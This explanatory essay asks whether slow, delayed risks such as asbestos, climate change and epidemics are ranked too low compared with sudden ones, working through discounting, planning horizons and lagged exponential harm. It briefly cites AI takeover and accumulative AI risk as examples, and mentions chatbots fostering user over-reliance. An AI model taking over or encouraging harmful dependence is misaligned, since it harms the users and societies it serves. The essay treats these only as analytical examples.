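# Are slow, delayed risks ranked too low compared with sudden ones?

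## What makes a risk slow, and what it would mean to rank it wrongly

People and governments face more dangers than they can deal with at once, so they rank them. These dangers differ in timing as well as size. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck the border region between Türkiye and Syria, killing more than 50,000 people in Türkiye and 5,900 in Syria, according to UN News' *One year on, for survivors of Türkiye-Syria quakes* (2024). Asbestos, a group of mineral fibres that builders valued for their strength and heat resistance, makes people ill many years after they breathe it in. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in *Asbestos* (2024) that exposure at work causes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide.

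An earthquake is a sudden risk because its harm arrives in a short, recognisable event. Asbestos is a slow risk, one whose harm appears long after its cause or builds up gradually. Many sources call the sudden kind "acute" and the slow kind "chronic", "creeping" or "lagged".

Do people, governments and forecasters rank slow risks too low because of their timing? One answer is that they do. Another is that sudden risks often deserve the priority they get. A third is that delay itself matters little, and the ranking is driven by some other property that slow risks often happen to share. We can't settle this by comparing the two death tolls above, because one is for a single event in two countries, the other is a yearly world total, and neither is a forecast.

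### Onset delay, gradual build-up and feedback delay

The word "slow" covers several properties that need not occur together. Onset delay is the time from now until the harm begins. Gradual build-up means that the harm comes in many small instalments, with no single event accounting for most of it. Feedback delay is the time between an action and the evidence of its effects.

Asbestos has all of these, which makes it a vivid but slightly misleading example. It causes mesothelioma, a cancer that mostly affects the lining of the lung and is almost always fatal. In *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the latency, or time between exposure and illness, at typically 30 years or more. A carpenter who breathes in fibres this year therefore faces an onset delay of decades. Across the trade, the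 deaths come one by one over many years. Meanwhile, an employer who skimped on protection sees no sign that they did anything wrong.

About 2,500 people a year died of mesothelioma in Britain in the 2010s, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1970s. Industry used asbestos heavily between 1950 and 1980, so anyone who judged the hazard by deaths in the early 1970s would have greatly underestimated how many would follow. Many of those later deaths were already committed harm, meaning harm that past actions have caused but nobody can yet see. The WHO likewise notes that deaths continue for many years after asbestos is banned.

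Committed harm can also make a slow risk rank too high. In *126 workers died in work-related incidents in 2025/26* (2026), HSE reports 126 workers killed in incidents over the year and 2,146 mesothelioma deaths in 2024, about seventeen times as many. But the incident deaths reflect working conditions last year, while the mesothelioma deaths mostly reflect conditions half a century ago. HSE notes that people now under 65 typically began work as controls on asbestos were becoming much tighter. A safety budget split in proportion to the two death counts would be spent partly on past exposures that nobody can now prevent.

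Other risks have only some of these properties. An earthquake does its damage suddenly, but a city that tightens its building code against earthquakes may wait fifty years for evidence that the code works. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of unauthorised disclosure of information, an identifiable event that investigators can examine, though its consequences may be delayed. A drought, by contrast, can begin with no onset delay and still do its damage gradually.

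Feedback delay also depends on how people look for evidence. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that benchmarks and one-off comparisons of chatbot answers give a strong signal about how good a reply seems at the time but a weak one about later consequences, such as growing over-reliance. In the cases it describes, the families of harmed users saw trouble grow over weeks. That is much faster than harm from asbestos, but a test that ends after one session will still miss it.

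Official definitions of slow and sudden risks use different criteria and do not always agree. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), in its *Sendai Framework Terminology on Disaster Risk Reduction*, classifies disasters by how they emerge. A slow-onset disaster "emerges gradually over time", as with drought, desertification or sea-level rise, while a sudden-onset disaster follows an event that emerges quickly or unexpectedly. The British government, in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), classifies risks partly by the response they need. Acute risks are discrete events that call for a sudden emergency response, whereas chronic risks gradually erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. UNDRR lists epidemic disease among its slow-onset examples, but the British register treats a pandemic as an acute risk, and one of the most serious. Both classifications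 are reasonable, because an epidemic grows gradually from its first cases but also forces a government into emergency measures within weeks.

Slow and sudden risks are also hard to separate in practice. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025 as a companion to the register, points out that chronic risks can make acute ones more likely and more serious. Climate change does this to severe weather. When a flood kills people, a statistician can attribute the deaths to the sudden event or to the slow process behind it, and the choice changes how large each risk looks.

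The table below omits feedback delay and crosses the other two properties. "Soon" and "late" refer to onset delay, and the cutoff between them is a matter of convention.

| | Sudden harm | Gradual harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Soon** | A major earthquake on a fault already close to slipping | A drought that has just begun |
| **Late** | A takeover by a future AI system, as writers usually picture it | Mesothelioma among workers who inhale asbestos this year |

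The bottom left cell is easy to overlook because people usually take "long-term risks" to mean gradual ones. Much of the debate about AI catastrophe belongs in that cell. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) observes that the conventional discussion concerns abrupt, decisive events caused by very advanced systems, and quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who explicitly takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller AI-induced disruptions weaken institutions over time until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Even this path is gradual only until the collapse. The British government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, alongside climate change and antimicrobial resistance.

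A late but sudden catastrophe complicates any simple claim about timing. Its lateness gives people a reason, good or bad, to rank it lower, but its suddenness may push it up, since a decisive event is easier to imagine and describe than gradual change. Li and colleagues think this is part of why existential threats attract so much public attention. Ranking such a risk high therefore doesn't show that someone weighs distant harm properly, because the vividness of the event may have made up for its distance. It is also unclear how distant such catastrophes are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes estimates of the chance of catastrophic harm from AI between 2025 and 2030, and harm that soon would move some of these risks into the top row.

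### Expected harm and the discount factor

Mis-ranking means placing one risk above another when a stated standard, correctly applied, would reverse the order. A ranking can be called wrong only against a standard, and different standards can give different orders. Someone who puts earthquakes above asbestos might care about deaths, years of life lost, the worst plausible outcome, or where the next million pounds would save the most people. Over 70% of mesothelioma deaths in Britain now occur in people over 75, so a count of lost years would give each of them less weight, on average, than the death of a young worker in a fall. The British register scores each risk on its "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version once assessors have set aside highly unlikely extremes, rather than on its average outcome.

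The most common standard is expected harm. Kasirzadeh lists it among several meanings of "risk": the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by its consequence. A 1% chance of wrong medical advice that would cost $500,000 comes to an expected cost of $5,000. For harm that stretches over time, one does this for every year and adds up the results. If p₁ is the probability of harm in year 1 and h₁ its size, and so on for later years, then

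expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + p₃h₃ + …

In this sum a death in year 40 counts as much as a death next year. Many economists and governments give later harm less weight, using a discount rate, r, which is the percentage by which the weight falls each year. The standard form, exponential discounting, multiplies harm in year t by 1/(1+r)^t. At a rate of 3%, a death in year 11 has a weight of 0.72 and a death in year 40 has a weight of 0.31. At 7%, the weights are 0.48 and 0.07. Economists disagree about how to choose the rate, and the choice greatly affects how much later harm counts.

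In this example, hazard A kills 1,000 people one year from now. Hazard B kills 100 people a year from year 11 through year 40, or 3,000 in all. The example treats both as certain to keep timing separate from uncertainty. The discounted totals are as follows.

| Discount rate | Hazard A | Hazard B | Worse hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 3,000 | B |
| 3% | 971 | 1,458 | B |
| 5% | 952 | 944 | A, narrowly |
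| 7% | 935 | 631 | A |

The order flips at a discount rate just under 5%. Two officials who agree on every fact about A and B can therefore rank them in opposite orders because they use different rates, even though both apply the standard correctly. Anyone who thinks the official using 7% is wrong has to dispute the rate. If an official accepts 3% and still puts A first, it is much easier to prove a mistake, because the ranking violates the official's own standard.

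At a given rate, discounting reduces harm according to the year in which it occurs, whether the harm is gradual or sudden. If B were replaced with a single disaster that killed 3,000 people in year 25, close to the middle of B's span, the discounted total would be 1,433 at 3% and 553 at 7%, not far from B's. Discounting therefore cannot explain why anyone would rank a gradual harm below a sudden one that is equally large and equally distant.

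Probability matters as much as the discount rate. If B depends on a disputed mechanism and has only an even chance of being real, its total at 3% drops to 729, and A ranks first. If A has an even chance of happening and B is certain, B ranks first even at 7%, by 631 to 467. Distant harms are often less certain than near ones, so a slow risk can rank low even when the people ranking it aren't impatient.

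### Fixed horizons

Some rankings handle time more crudely, counting harm up to a cut-off date and ignoring the rest. With a five-year horizon, A counts for 1,000 deaths and B for none, and B still counts for none at ten years. At twenty years the two tie if deaths aren't discounted, and B's full toll is counted only at forty. Such a cut-off is equivalent to a discount rate of zero before the date and an infinite one after it, which few people would defend as a view about the value of lives.

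Assessors limit how far ahead they look for practical reasons. The British government judges the likelihood of malicious acts, such as cyber attacks, over the next two years, and of accidents and natural hazards over the next five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. It chose five years for the second group because assessors could judge those risks with confidence that far ahead, according to *About the National Risk Register*, the introduction to the 2023 edition. These limits are sensible for emergency planning, but they lead to mis-ranking when someone reads the resulting list as an account of which dangers matter most.

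The British system would probably put a hazard like B in its separate analysis of chronic risks rather than score it zero. That analysis doesn't score probability or impact, because the government considers such scores less effective for chronic risks, so B would have no number to compare with A's. A late but sudden hazard fits neither document well. For example, a dam that is certain to fail in year 12 has almost no chance of failing within five years, but its failure would not be a continuous erosion either.

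The effect of the time horizon is easy to see when the same people rank the same risks over two periods. In its annual survey of experts and leaders for *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), the World Economic Forum asked for both a two-year and a ten-year outlook.

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | 19 |
| Critical change to Earth systems | 24 | 3 |
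| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

The Forum interprets AI's low two-year rank as a sign that respondents see its risks as still relatively distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict. The rankings are opinions about severity, so they cannot establish which risks are worse, but they do show that a headline about "the top global risk" depends heavily on the period the question covers. It is consistent to rank ecosystem collapse 26th over two years and 2nd over ten, so the two-year list alone does not show that respondents neglect slow risks.

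### Where an error can enter

Suppose we have agreed to rank risks by expected deaths, with a 3% discount rate and no cut-off. B should then come first, but somebody could still go wrong in at least four places.

One is the estimate of size. An analyst who looks at B during its first ten years finds no deaths, much as the mortality figures of the early 1970s showed little of the harm asbestos would later cause. Even an analyst who detects the hazard can get the order wrong, because at 3%, estimating 66 deaths a year for B instead of 100 is enough to put A first.

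A ranking can also be wrong because the analyst has the right numbers but gives later harm the wrong weight, for example by accepting a discount rate of 3% on reflection and then choosing as if it were 7%. Psychologists and economists particularly suspect hyperbolic discounting, which is steep over short delays and flatter over long ones. More information about B's victims would not correct this error, since the analyst already knows how many there will be.

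Attention is harder to judge against a standard, because nobody measures it in deaths. A minister may read an accurate briefing on B, agree with it, and still spend the week on A because reporters are asking about A. Li and colleagues are concerned with the attention given to accumulative AI risk, which is harm that builds up through many uses or small changes without one decisive event. They argue that such harm is less visible than a catastrophe and that lower visibility "does not establish lower significance", but they do not claim that accumulative risks are more serious. Their argument would hold even if every published estimate of those risks were correct.

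Finally, risks are ranked by how much money or effort goes to them, and the right order here may differ from the order of harm. Suppose B is the worse hazard, but £10 million would save 100 people if spent on A and only 20 if spent on B. The next £10 million should then go to A. Committed harm is the extreme case, because it is too late to prevent and only treatment and care remain. Spending that looks too low for the number of deaths may therefore be about right if more money would change little.

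An error in one of these places need not appear in the others. More than 50 WHO member states have banned asbestos, even though its latency hides the benefit of a ban for decades, so long feedback delay does not always prevent action. Conversely, a public may rate a slow danger as grave, even when it knows the numbers, while its government spends almost nothing on it. Evidence about one place therefore does not automatically apply to another. An experiment in which volunteers steeply discount next year's money is relevant to how they value later outcomes, but it does not establish whether a health ministry underestimates asbestos. Likewise, a count of newspaper stories about earthquakes does not establish whether the ministry's budget is wrong.

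## The case that slow risks are ranked too low

The argument is that people take precautions when they are worried, worry mainly about what they have experienced, and experience little of a slow harm until late. If all three claims are true, we should expect slow risks to be ranked too low even where the facts are public and undisputed. The psychologist Elke Weber used this argument in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006) to explain why citizens and officials were much less concerned about global warming than climate scientists were.

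### Why slow harm causes little worry

Weber starts from the claim that fear and worry work as an alarm, alerting people that something needs doing and pushing them to do it, whereas analysis is slower and takes effort. When feeling and analysis disagree, people usually follow the feeling. Someone with a phobia, for example, avoids the feared thing despite knowing that this is pointless. Global warming is the opposite case, because analysis shows that the danger is serious but people don't feel alarmed. As evidence that worry leads to precaution, Weber notes that women worry more than men about financial risks, and also join voluntary pension plans in greater numbers and pay more in. That is only a correlation, and other differences between the groups could explain it.

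The link between experience and worry has better support, from an experiment Weber ran with two colleagues. People chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other, nine cards in ten paid $10 and one in ten paid nothing. Some participants learned this by turning over cards for as long as they liked, and only 24% chose the sure $9. Others saw pie charts of the same payoffs, and 72% chose it. In Weber's account, people who learn from experience give recent results the most weight. A rare bad card usually hasn't come up recently, but when it has, they overreact.

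The experiment involved no delays, so it is evidence about rare outcomes rather than delayed ones. Weber applies the result to climate by arguing that serious, noticeable damage from warming was still rare in many regions, so most people were like someone who has turned over only good cards. People in a city that hasn't had an earthquake for a century are in the same position. But an earthquake makes the risk obvious when it eventually comes, whereas a hurricane alarms people about warming only if they believe warming contributed to it.

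Statistics can frighten people who have no experience of a hazard. Some parents refuse a childhood vaccine after reading that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards, while doctors who have seen thousands of uneventful vaccinations recommend it. Weber argues that climate projections don't cause similar alarm because descriptions frighten people when the hazard seems catastrophic and uncontrollable, as dread risks do, and gradual warming seems neither. A resident of Miami, for example, can imagine moving to Vancouver. People also tend to picture distant events in abstract terms, which carry little emotion, while the cost of preventing them is immediate and concrete. Weber regards hyperbolic discounting as mostly a restatement of this pattern, and offers the difference between abstract and concrete pictures as a possible cause.

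People also seem to have a limited capacity for worry. In a study of Argentine farmers that Weber describes, researchers presented a farm decision twice, the second time with a forecast of an unfavourable season. The farmers became more worried about climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation was the same. If worry generally works like this, each new sudden event can push slow risks down the list without anyone changing their mind about them. But the study is also a problem for the strictest form of Weber's argument, because a forecast alone was enough to worry the farmers. The forecast concerned their own crops in the coming season, so perhaps a description can cause worry when the harm is close.

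Weber expects the problem to correct itself eventually, since people will learn from growing damage what they did not learn from projections, but warns that "such lessons may arrive too late for corrective action". The claim that slow risks are ranked too low depends heavily on this warning being right, because if people could wait for the damage and then fix it cheaply, their early lack of concern would do little harm.

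### Short horizons in government and finance

In *Missing the Slow Train*, published by the Wilson Center, the futures researcher Robert Olson (2016) extends the argument from individuals to governments. He borrows the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's idea that human brains respond best to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and instantaneous. Slow problems usually have none of these properties. Olson's example is that influenza can kill more than 40,000 Americans in a year and cause little concern, whereas terrorists who killed a few dozen people with a disease would dominate the news. The example doesn't really support a claim about timing, though, because flu also kills quickly and differs from the terrorist attack in that nobody intends the deaths.

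In the same report, David Rejeski estimates more specifically that changes of less than roughly 2–3% a year tend to escape political notice. If he is right, a problem that grows by 2% a year could double within a working lifetime (35 years) without ever seeming urgent. The threshold is a rule of thumb, and Olson gives only a few examples of it, such as US college tuition, which rises by more than 6% a year and makes headlines.

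Olson and Rejeski (2017), in *Blindsided by Change*, a report for the Environmental Law Institute, apply the same reasoning to environmental policy. They add that political appointees in the US government stay for two years on average, so an official who acts on a slow threat will probably have left before anyone can see the result. They also misread their source when they write that 84 of 88 slow-moving environmental problems were clear policy failures. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) examined 88 cases that people had called false alarms, and found four in which a government had regulated a risk that turned out not to exist. Most of the others were real risks, unsettled questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where reducing one risk increased another. These findings show that many alleged false alarms were not false, but they don't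 measure how often governments neglect slow problems.

The agency's case histories are more useful, although they don't all support the same conclusion. Experts warned about the health effects of leaded petrol in 1925, but countries began to phase it out only in the 1970s. In Minamata, Japan, however, officials identified a severe illness in 1956 and attributed it to factory effluent. The factory kept using the process responsible until 1968, although the victims were visible throughout. The European Environment Agency blames a company that obstructed research and a government that put industrial growth first, and more worry among officials might not have changed that.

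Speaking to insurers as governor of the Bank of England, Mark Carney (2015) argued in *Breaking the tragedy of the horizon* that the worst effects of climate change lie beyond the horizons of almost everyone with the power to prevent them. Monetary policy extends about two years ahead, and financial stability policy about a decade. By the time climate change is a defining issue for financial stability, Carney said, "it may already be too late". This explanation doesn't depend on psychology, since every official can be doing their job correctly. The ranking looks wrong only when we judge the whole system by a standard that includes later harm, because no one's job covers the years in which most of that harm falls.

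Delay makes warming harder to limit because warming depends on cumulative emissions. Suppose the world can emit only 20 more years' worth at today's rate and still meet its temperature target. It could cut emissions to zero in a straight line over 40 years if it started now, but it would have only 20 years to do so if it waited ten years, because half the allowed emissions would already have been used.

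Carney also observed that insurers were among the most determined advocates of early action. Their inflation-adjusted losses from weather had risen from about $10 billion a year in the 1980s to about $50 billion. Weber would expect people with direct experience to push for action, but insurers also had an unusually clear financial interest.

The literary scholar Rob Nixon focuses more on who gets hurt. *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011) defines slow violence as "a violence of delayed destruction that is dispersed across time and space". Examples include toxic waste and the radioactive aftermath of nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands. Nixon argues that politicians treat such harm as "critical yet not urgent" because the benefits of preventing it will come during someone else's term of office. The casualties often go uncounted, which makes it harder to win legal protection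 or compensation. Nixon chose these cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't establish how common the pattern is. Many of the victims were also poor and far from the people making the decisions, so they might have been treated no better if the harm had been immediate.

### Why delay matters most when a hazard is growing

Nixon writes that slow violence is often "not just attritional but also exponential". The case for ranking slow risks higher is strongest when their harm grows this way.

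Suppose that exposure to a hazard doubles every d years, and that harm appears L years after exposure. The harm we see this year comes from exposure L years ago. Since then exposure has doubled L/d times, so this year's exposure will eventually cause

2^(L/d) × the harm visible this year.

The same factor applies to running totals, so all the harm committed so far, including the part that has already appeared, is 2^(L/d) times the harm that has appeared.

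With d = 2 and L = 10, there are five doublings and the factor is 32. If a regulator will tolerate 100 illnesses a year from a chemical and bans it on the day the rate reaches 100, exposure is by then high enough to cause 3,200 a year. Even if the ban ends all exposure at once, illnesses will rise for another ten years, to 3,200 a year, before they stop. About 290 people had fallen ill by the day of the ban, and roughly 8,900 more will follow. To keep illnesses within the limit, the regulator would have had to act at about three a year, a rate that would be hard to distinguish from chance.

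The delay is ten years in every row of this table. Only the growth of exposure changes.

| Exposure | Harm from this year's exposure, as a multiple of visible harm |
|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1,024 |
| Doubles every 2 years | 32 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 4 |
| Grows 2% a year | 1.2 |
| Constant | 1 |
| Halves every 10 years | 0.5 |

When exposure is constant, this year's toll accurately predicts the harm this year's exposure will cause, however long the delay. When exposure is falling, the current toll overstates that future harm, as with mesothelioma in Britain now. The row for 2% growth poses a problem for Olson and Rejeski's argument. When a problem grows too slowly for politicians to notice, a ten-year delay hides very little of the harm, so their two complaints about slow threats, gradual growth and late damage, seldom both apply in full.

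A short delay can do as much damage as a long one if the same number of doublings fit into it. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in control of Covid-19*, estimated that European cases doubled about every three days before restrictions slowed them, and that restrictions took about nine days to affect the case figures. At that rate, cases would grow about eightfold (2³) during the delay. In the UK, daily confirmed cases did rise about eightfold in the nine days after the government first asked people with symptoms to isolate.

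Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled*, studied the rule of locking down once active cases are "scary enough to decision makers". Active cases peaked at 8 times their level at lockdown in Italy and 10 times in France, partly because patients stayed ill for weeks. A government following this rule must therefore lock down while cases are far below what its hospitals can handle. Ireland (2025), in *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds*, reports the official estimate that locking down a week earlier could have avoided 23,000 deaths in England's first wave.

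The formula assumes steady growth, a fixed lag and no early indicator, and each assumption can be wrong. If exposure doubles twice and then levels off for the rest of the 10 years, the factor is 4 instead of 32. A variable lag also lowers the factor, because the quickest cases give some warning. If half of the illnesses appear after 5 years and half after 15, the average lag is still 10 years but the factor falls to about 11.

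Many HIV infections can go unnoticed for years, since AIDS takes about ten years to develop after infection, according to *Estimating the incidence and diagnosed proportion of HIV infections in Japan*. *Estimated Annual Number of HIV Infections* (Bosh, Hall and colleagues, 2021) estimates that annual infections in the United States rose from 20,000 in 1981, when doctors reported the first AIDS cases, to 130,400 in 1984. Statisticians can estimate past infections from the number of AIDS cases, but this method works less well for recent infections because few of them have led to AIDS yet.

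A good early indicator can remove the problem. If a blood test detects the chemical's effects one year after exposure, the delay that matters is one year, and the factor drops from 32 to 1.4. If the regulator can track exposure, for instance through sales, the factor drops to 1. The illnesses still take ten years to appear, but the regulator no longer has to wait for them. Olson and Rejeski credit satellite images of the ozone hole with speeding up the response to ozone depletion, and they praise an annual report card on the health of Chesapeake Bay for the same reason.

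An indicator's usefulness depends on agreement about how its readings relate to later harm. Industry described the lead levels in people's bodies as normal until independent scientists showed in the 1960s and 1970s that they were hundreds of times higher than before the industrial revolution.

### What would count against this view

If two hazards match in size, in who the victims are and in how easily people can control them, but one does its harm later, this view predicts that people will rank the later one lower, and by more than they would endorse on reflection. That allows for any discount rate they accept. At 3% a year, 1,000 deaths in 20 years' time weigh as much as about 554 now, so a person who accepts that rate but treats the later deaths as equal to 300 now would be making the predicted error. The view is wrong about what drives the ranking if people treat the later deaths as equal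 to about 554 now, or if the gap disappears once the hazards match in dread and controllability.

Weber's account also implies that a vivid picture of a delayed harm should raise its rank even when the numbers stay the same, and should do less for an immediate harm that people already feel. When a harm keeps doubling, people who wait until it is visible should act later, relative to their own limits, the more times it doubles during the delay. Experiments on delayed feedback can test whether people make the mistake of waiting. Data on news coverage and public spending can show where attention and money go, but they rarely isolate the effect of delay.

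If defenders of this view explain every prompt government response to a slow risk by saying that an early indicator made the harm visible, no example could count against them. To support the view, they would have to say in advance which hazards have a good indicator, and then find that governments act late on the others.

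## The case that sudden risks often deserve priority

An official who deals with a sudden risk before a slow one of the same size may be right by their own standard. Later harm may deserve less weight, people may have time to adapt to it or find out whether it is real, and many deaths at once may be worse than the same number spread over decades. These arguments don't all favour the same risks. Discounting later harm depends only on when the harm occurs, whereas the argument about many deaths at once applies equally to an earthquake next year and one in fifty years.

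### Discounting and the Ramsey rule

Economists usually justify a discount rate with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, who laid its foundations in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), is the yearly percentage by which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. Eta (η) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. Multiplying η by g gives the discount for wealth. If our descendants are richer than we are, losing a pound will hurt them less than it would hurt us.

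Small differences in these numbers have a large effect over a century. In a 2006 review for the British government, the economist Nicholas Stern set δ at 0.1%, to allow for the small chance that humanity would not survive. With η at 1 and g at 1.3%, his discount rate was 1.4%. William Nordhaus, another climate economist, set δ at 1.5%, η at 2 and g at 2%, which gives a rate of 5.5%, close to the returns investors were earning. Damage of 1,000 in 100 years' time counts for about 249 today at Stern's rate and about 5 at Nordhaus's.

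Most of the gap comes from the discount for wealth, which is 1.3% for Stern and 4% for Nordhaus, rather than from impatience. If Nordhaus had used Stern's δ, the rate would still have been 4.1%, and the damage would have counted for only 18. Someone who thinks it wrong to discount wellbeing for time alone can therefore still give distant damage very little weight if they expect future people to be much richer. That expectation is least secure for the worst slow risks. If a hazard would stop growth altogether, g is zero and the discount for wealth disappears.

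### Official rates at the end of 2026

The British Treasury uses an extended version of the rule. Until October 2026 it set δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and g at 2%, then added 1% for catastrophic risk, for a discount rate of 3.5%. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended 3%. They lowered g to 1.5%, because the old figure reflected growth between 1949 and 1999, and raised η to 1.25. They also subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of rare economic disasters makes it more valuable to provide for the future. This gave 1.875%, which they rounded to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance. Finally, they added 1% because the benefits of most public projects rise and fall with the economy.

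The government confirmed the cut to 3% in the Budget and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026). Departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when proposing significant public spending. The Treasury updated its approach to discounting on 28 October.

American policy has recently returned to higher discount rates. Under guidance from 2003, regulators used rates of 3% and 7%. In 2023, the White House budget office replaced these with a rate of 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects after 2163, as the law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains. A 2025 executive order revoked the new guidance and restored the 2003 version, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. OIRA, the office that reviews federal regulations, uses 7% when adding up costs and savings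 under Executive Order 14192 (*Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). The budget office also published discount rates in March 2026, but they don't apply to regulatory analysis (OMB 2026).

Specialists as well as politicians criticized the low American discount rate. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, by one of the nine experts who reviewed the 2023 proposal, reports that most of the reviewers thought the proposed changes to discounting were ill-advised.

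The table applies each rate to two slow harms. The deaths could be among workers who inhale a chemical this year and develop cancer 20 years later.

| Yearly rate | Source of the rate | Present weight of 1,000 deaths in 20 years | Present weight of 1,000 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | Stern | 757 | 249 |
| 3% | UK since October 2026; lower US rate | 554 | 52 |
| 3.5% | UK until October 2026 | 503 | 32 |
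| 5.5% | Nordhaus | 343 | 5 |
| 7% | Higher US rate | 258 | 1 |

At 7%, a regulator would have to prevent nearly four of these cancers to match one fatal fall prevented today, and at 3%, nearly two. The last column holds each rate constant for a century, so it overstates how much the British rate discounts later damage. Freeman and Groom recommend lowering the rate to 2.5% after 30 years and 2.25% after 75, because growth may be slower in the long run. On that schedule, the damage would count for 78 instead of 52.

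### Should anyone discount lives?

The discount for wealth is hard to defend when the harm is a death, because being richer doesn't make death less bad for people. The Treasury therefore used a separate rate for health, starting at 1.5%, and the flood guidance *FCERM grant in aid* told planners to apply it to risks to life. At that rate, our 1,000 cancer deaths count as 742, rather than 503 at the old standard rate.

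Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate. They would have officials convert health into money, raise its value by perhaps 2% a year as incomes grow, and then discount at the usual 3%. The net rate would be about 1%, and the cancers would count for 823. So the headline rate can be much higher than the rate at which a British official would in effect discount a later death.

Some health economists doubt that it makes sense to discount health in the same way as money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes points out that people cannot save health as they can money, and suggests that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later.

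Ramsey thought it indefensible to count later wellbeing for less just because it is later. CETEx's *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* argues for setting δ to zero for similar reasons. Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5% but admitted that there are few good estimates of what the public prefers. For projects that affect several generations, they want officials to publish the undiscounted benefits for each year as well, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

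Refusing to discount lives while discounting money leads to a paradox, which the health researchers Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin described in 1983. A ministry with £1 million for saving lives could invest it at 3% and have enough to save twice as many people in 24 years. If a life saved later counts as much as one saved now, the ministry should wait, and in 24 years it will have the same reason to wait again. The paradox disappears if the cost of saving a life rises as fast as the fund. Otherwise, the ministry needs some reason to save people sooner.

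Discounting can therefore justify ranking a slow hazard only somewhat lower over the latencies typical of disease. Suppose an official treats a cancer risk as a tenth as serious as an equally deadly accident risk. Even at an annual discount rate of 7%, the cancers would have to be 34 years away to justify that, or 78 years away at 3%. People in experiments often discount faster than this, but their impatience doesn't show that the official is right.

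### Time to adapt

Slow harm also gives people time to respond. Suppose a sudden disaster would kill 1,000 people in a day, while a gradual one would kill 100 a year for ten years if nobody did anything. If people halve the gradual disaster's yearly toll from the fourth year, it kills 650. A forecaster who assumes that nobody will respond overestimates that toll by more than half. The gradual disaster should therefore rank below the sudden one.

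Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, proposed as a "law of slow-moving disasters" that people always find a way to avoid a slow disaster they can see coming. His examples included the fear of nuclear war and Thomas Malthus's prediction that population would outgrow the food supply. Nuclear war is an odd choice, because the missiles would do most of their damage within hours. The Cold War also ended when the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised most of the people who had been trying to prevent a war.

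Survivorship bias is a deeper problem with learning from such a list. If a slow disaster had destroyed civilisation, nobody would be here to add it to the list, so we would see an unbroken record of survival whether such disasters were impossible or merely uncommon. Smaller disasters leave plenty of survivors to record them, but the law is too vague to test on these because it has no deadline and no limit on how many people can die before we count as having failed to avoid the disaster.

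Even the best examples of people fixing slow risks give little reason to relax. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain refrigerants could destroy the ozone layer, governments agreed to control them in 1987, and scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to recover around 2066. This great success happened because people took the warning seriously. If officials ranked slow risks low because somebody always fixes them, fewer people would be working on the fixes.

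Smoking is a harder case for Adams. Researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 that it causes lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General confirmed the link in 1964. The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to under 12% in 2022, so people did adapt. But the Surgeon General's office reported in 2014 that smoking had killed more than 20 million Americans prematurely since the 1964 report. The WHO estimates that tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year worldwide. A defender of the law could say that humanity is still avoiding this disaster, but then the law would be compatible with tens of millions of deaths that people foresaw.

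The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more careful case for relying on adaptation in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing particular dangers) with resilience (the ability to cope with whatever happens). A government that prepares for one specific danger wastes its money if the danger never arrives, whereas wealth, skilled people and scientific knowledge are useful in almost any emergency. Wildavsky also argued that people become safer through trial and error. Regulators who forbid anything that nobody has proved safe may prevent people from discovering safer alternatives to the dangers they already live with.

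Wildavsky accepted that anticipation works better when people can predict a danger well and know how to prevent it. Smoking and asbestos eventually met both conditions. Trial and error also requires errors to show up while people can still correct them. Farmers in a drought can see the soil drying out and change what they plant, but when a disease takes 30 years to appear, every trial looks successful until then.

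In the example of 100 deaths a year, people could halve the toll because they could still prevent the later deaths. If all the exposure had taken place before the first death, the response would have come too late and all 1,000 people would have died. The chance to adapt is therefore a good reason to rank a gradual harm below a sudden one of the same forecast size if the gradual harm is visible, but not if it is hidden, however long the damage takes to appear.

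### Waiting to learn

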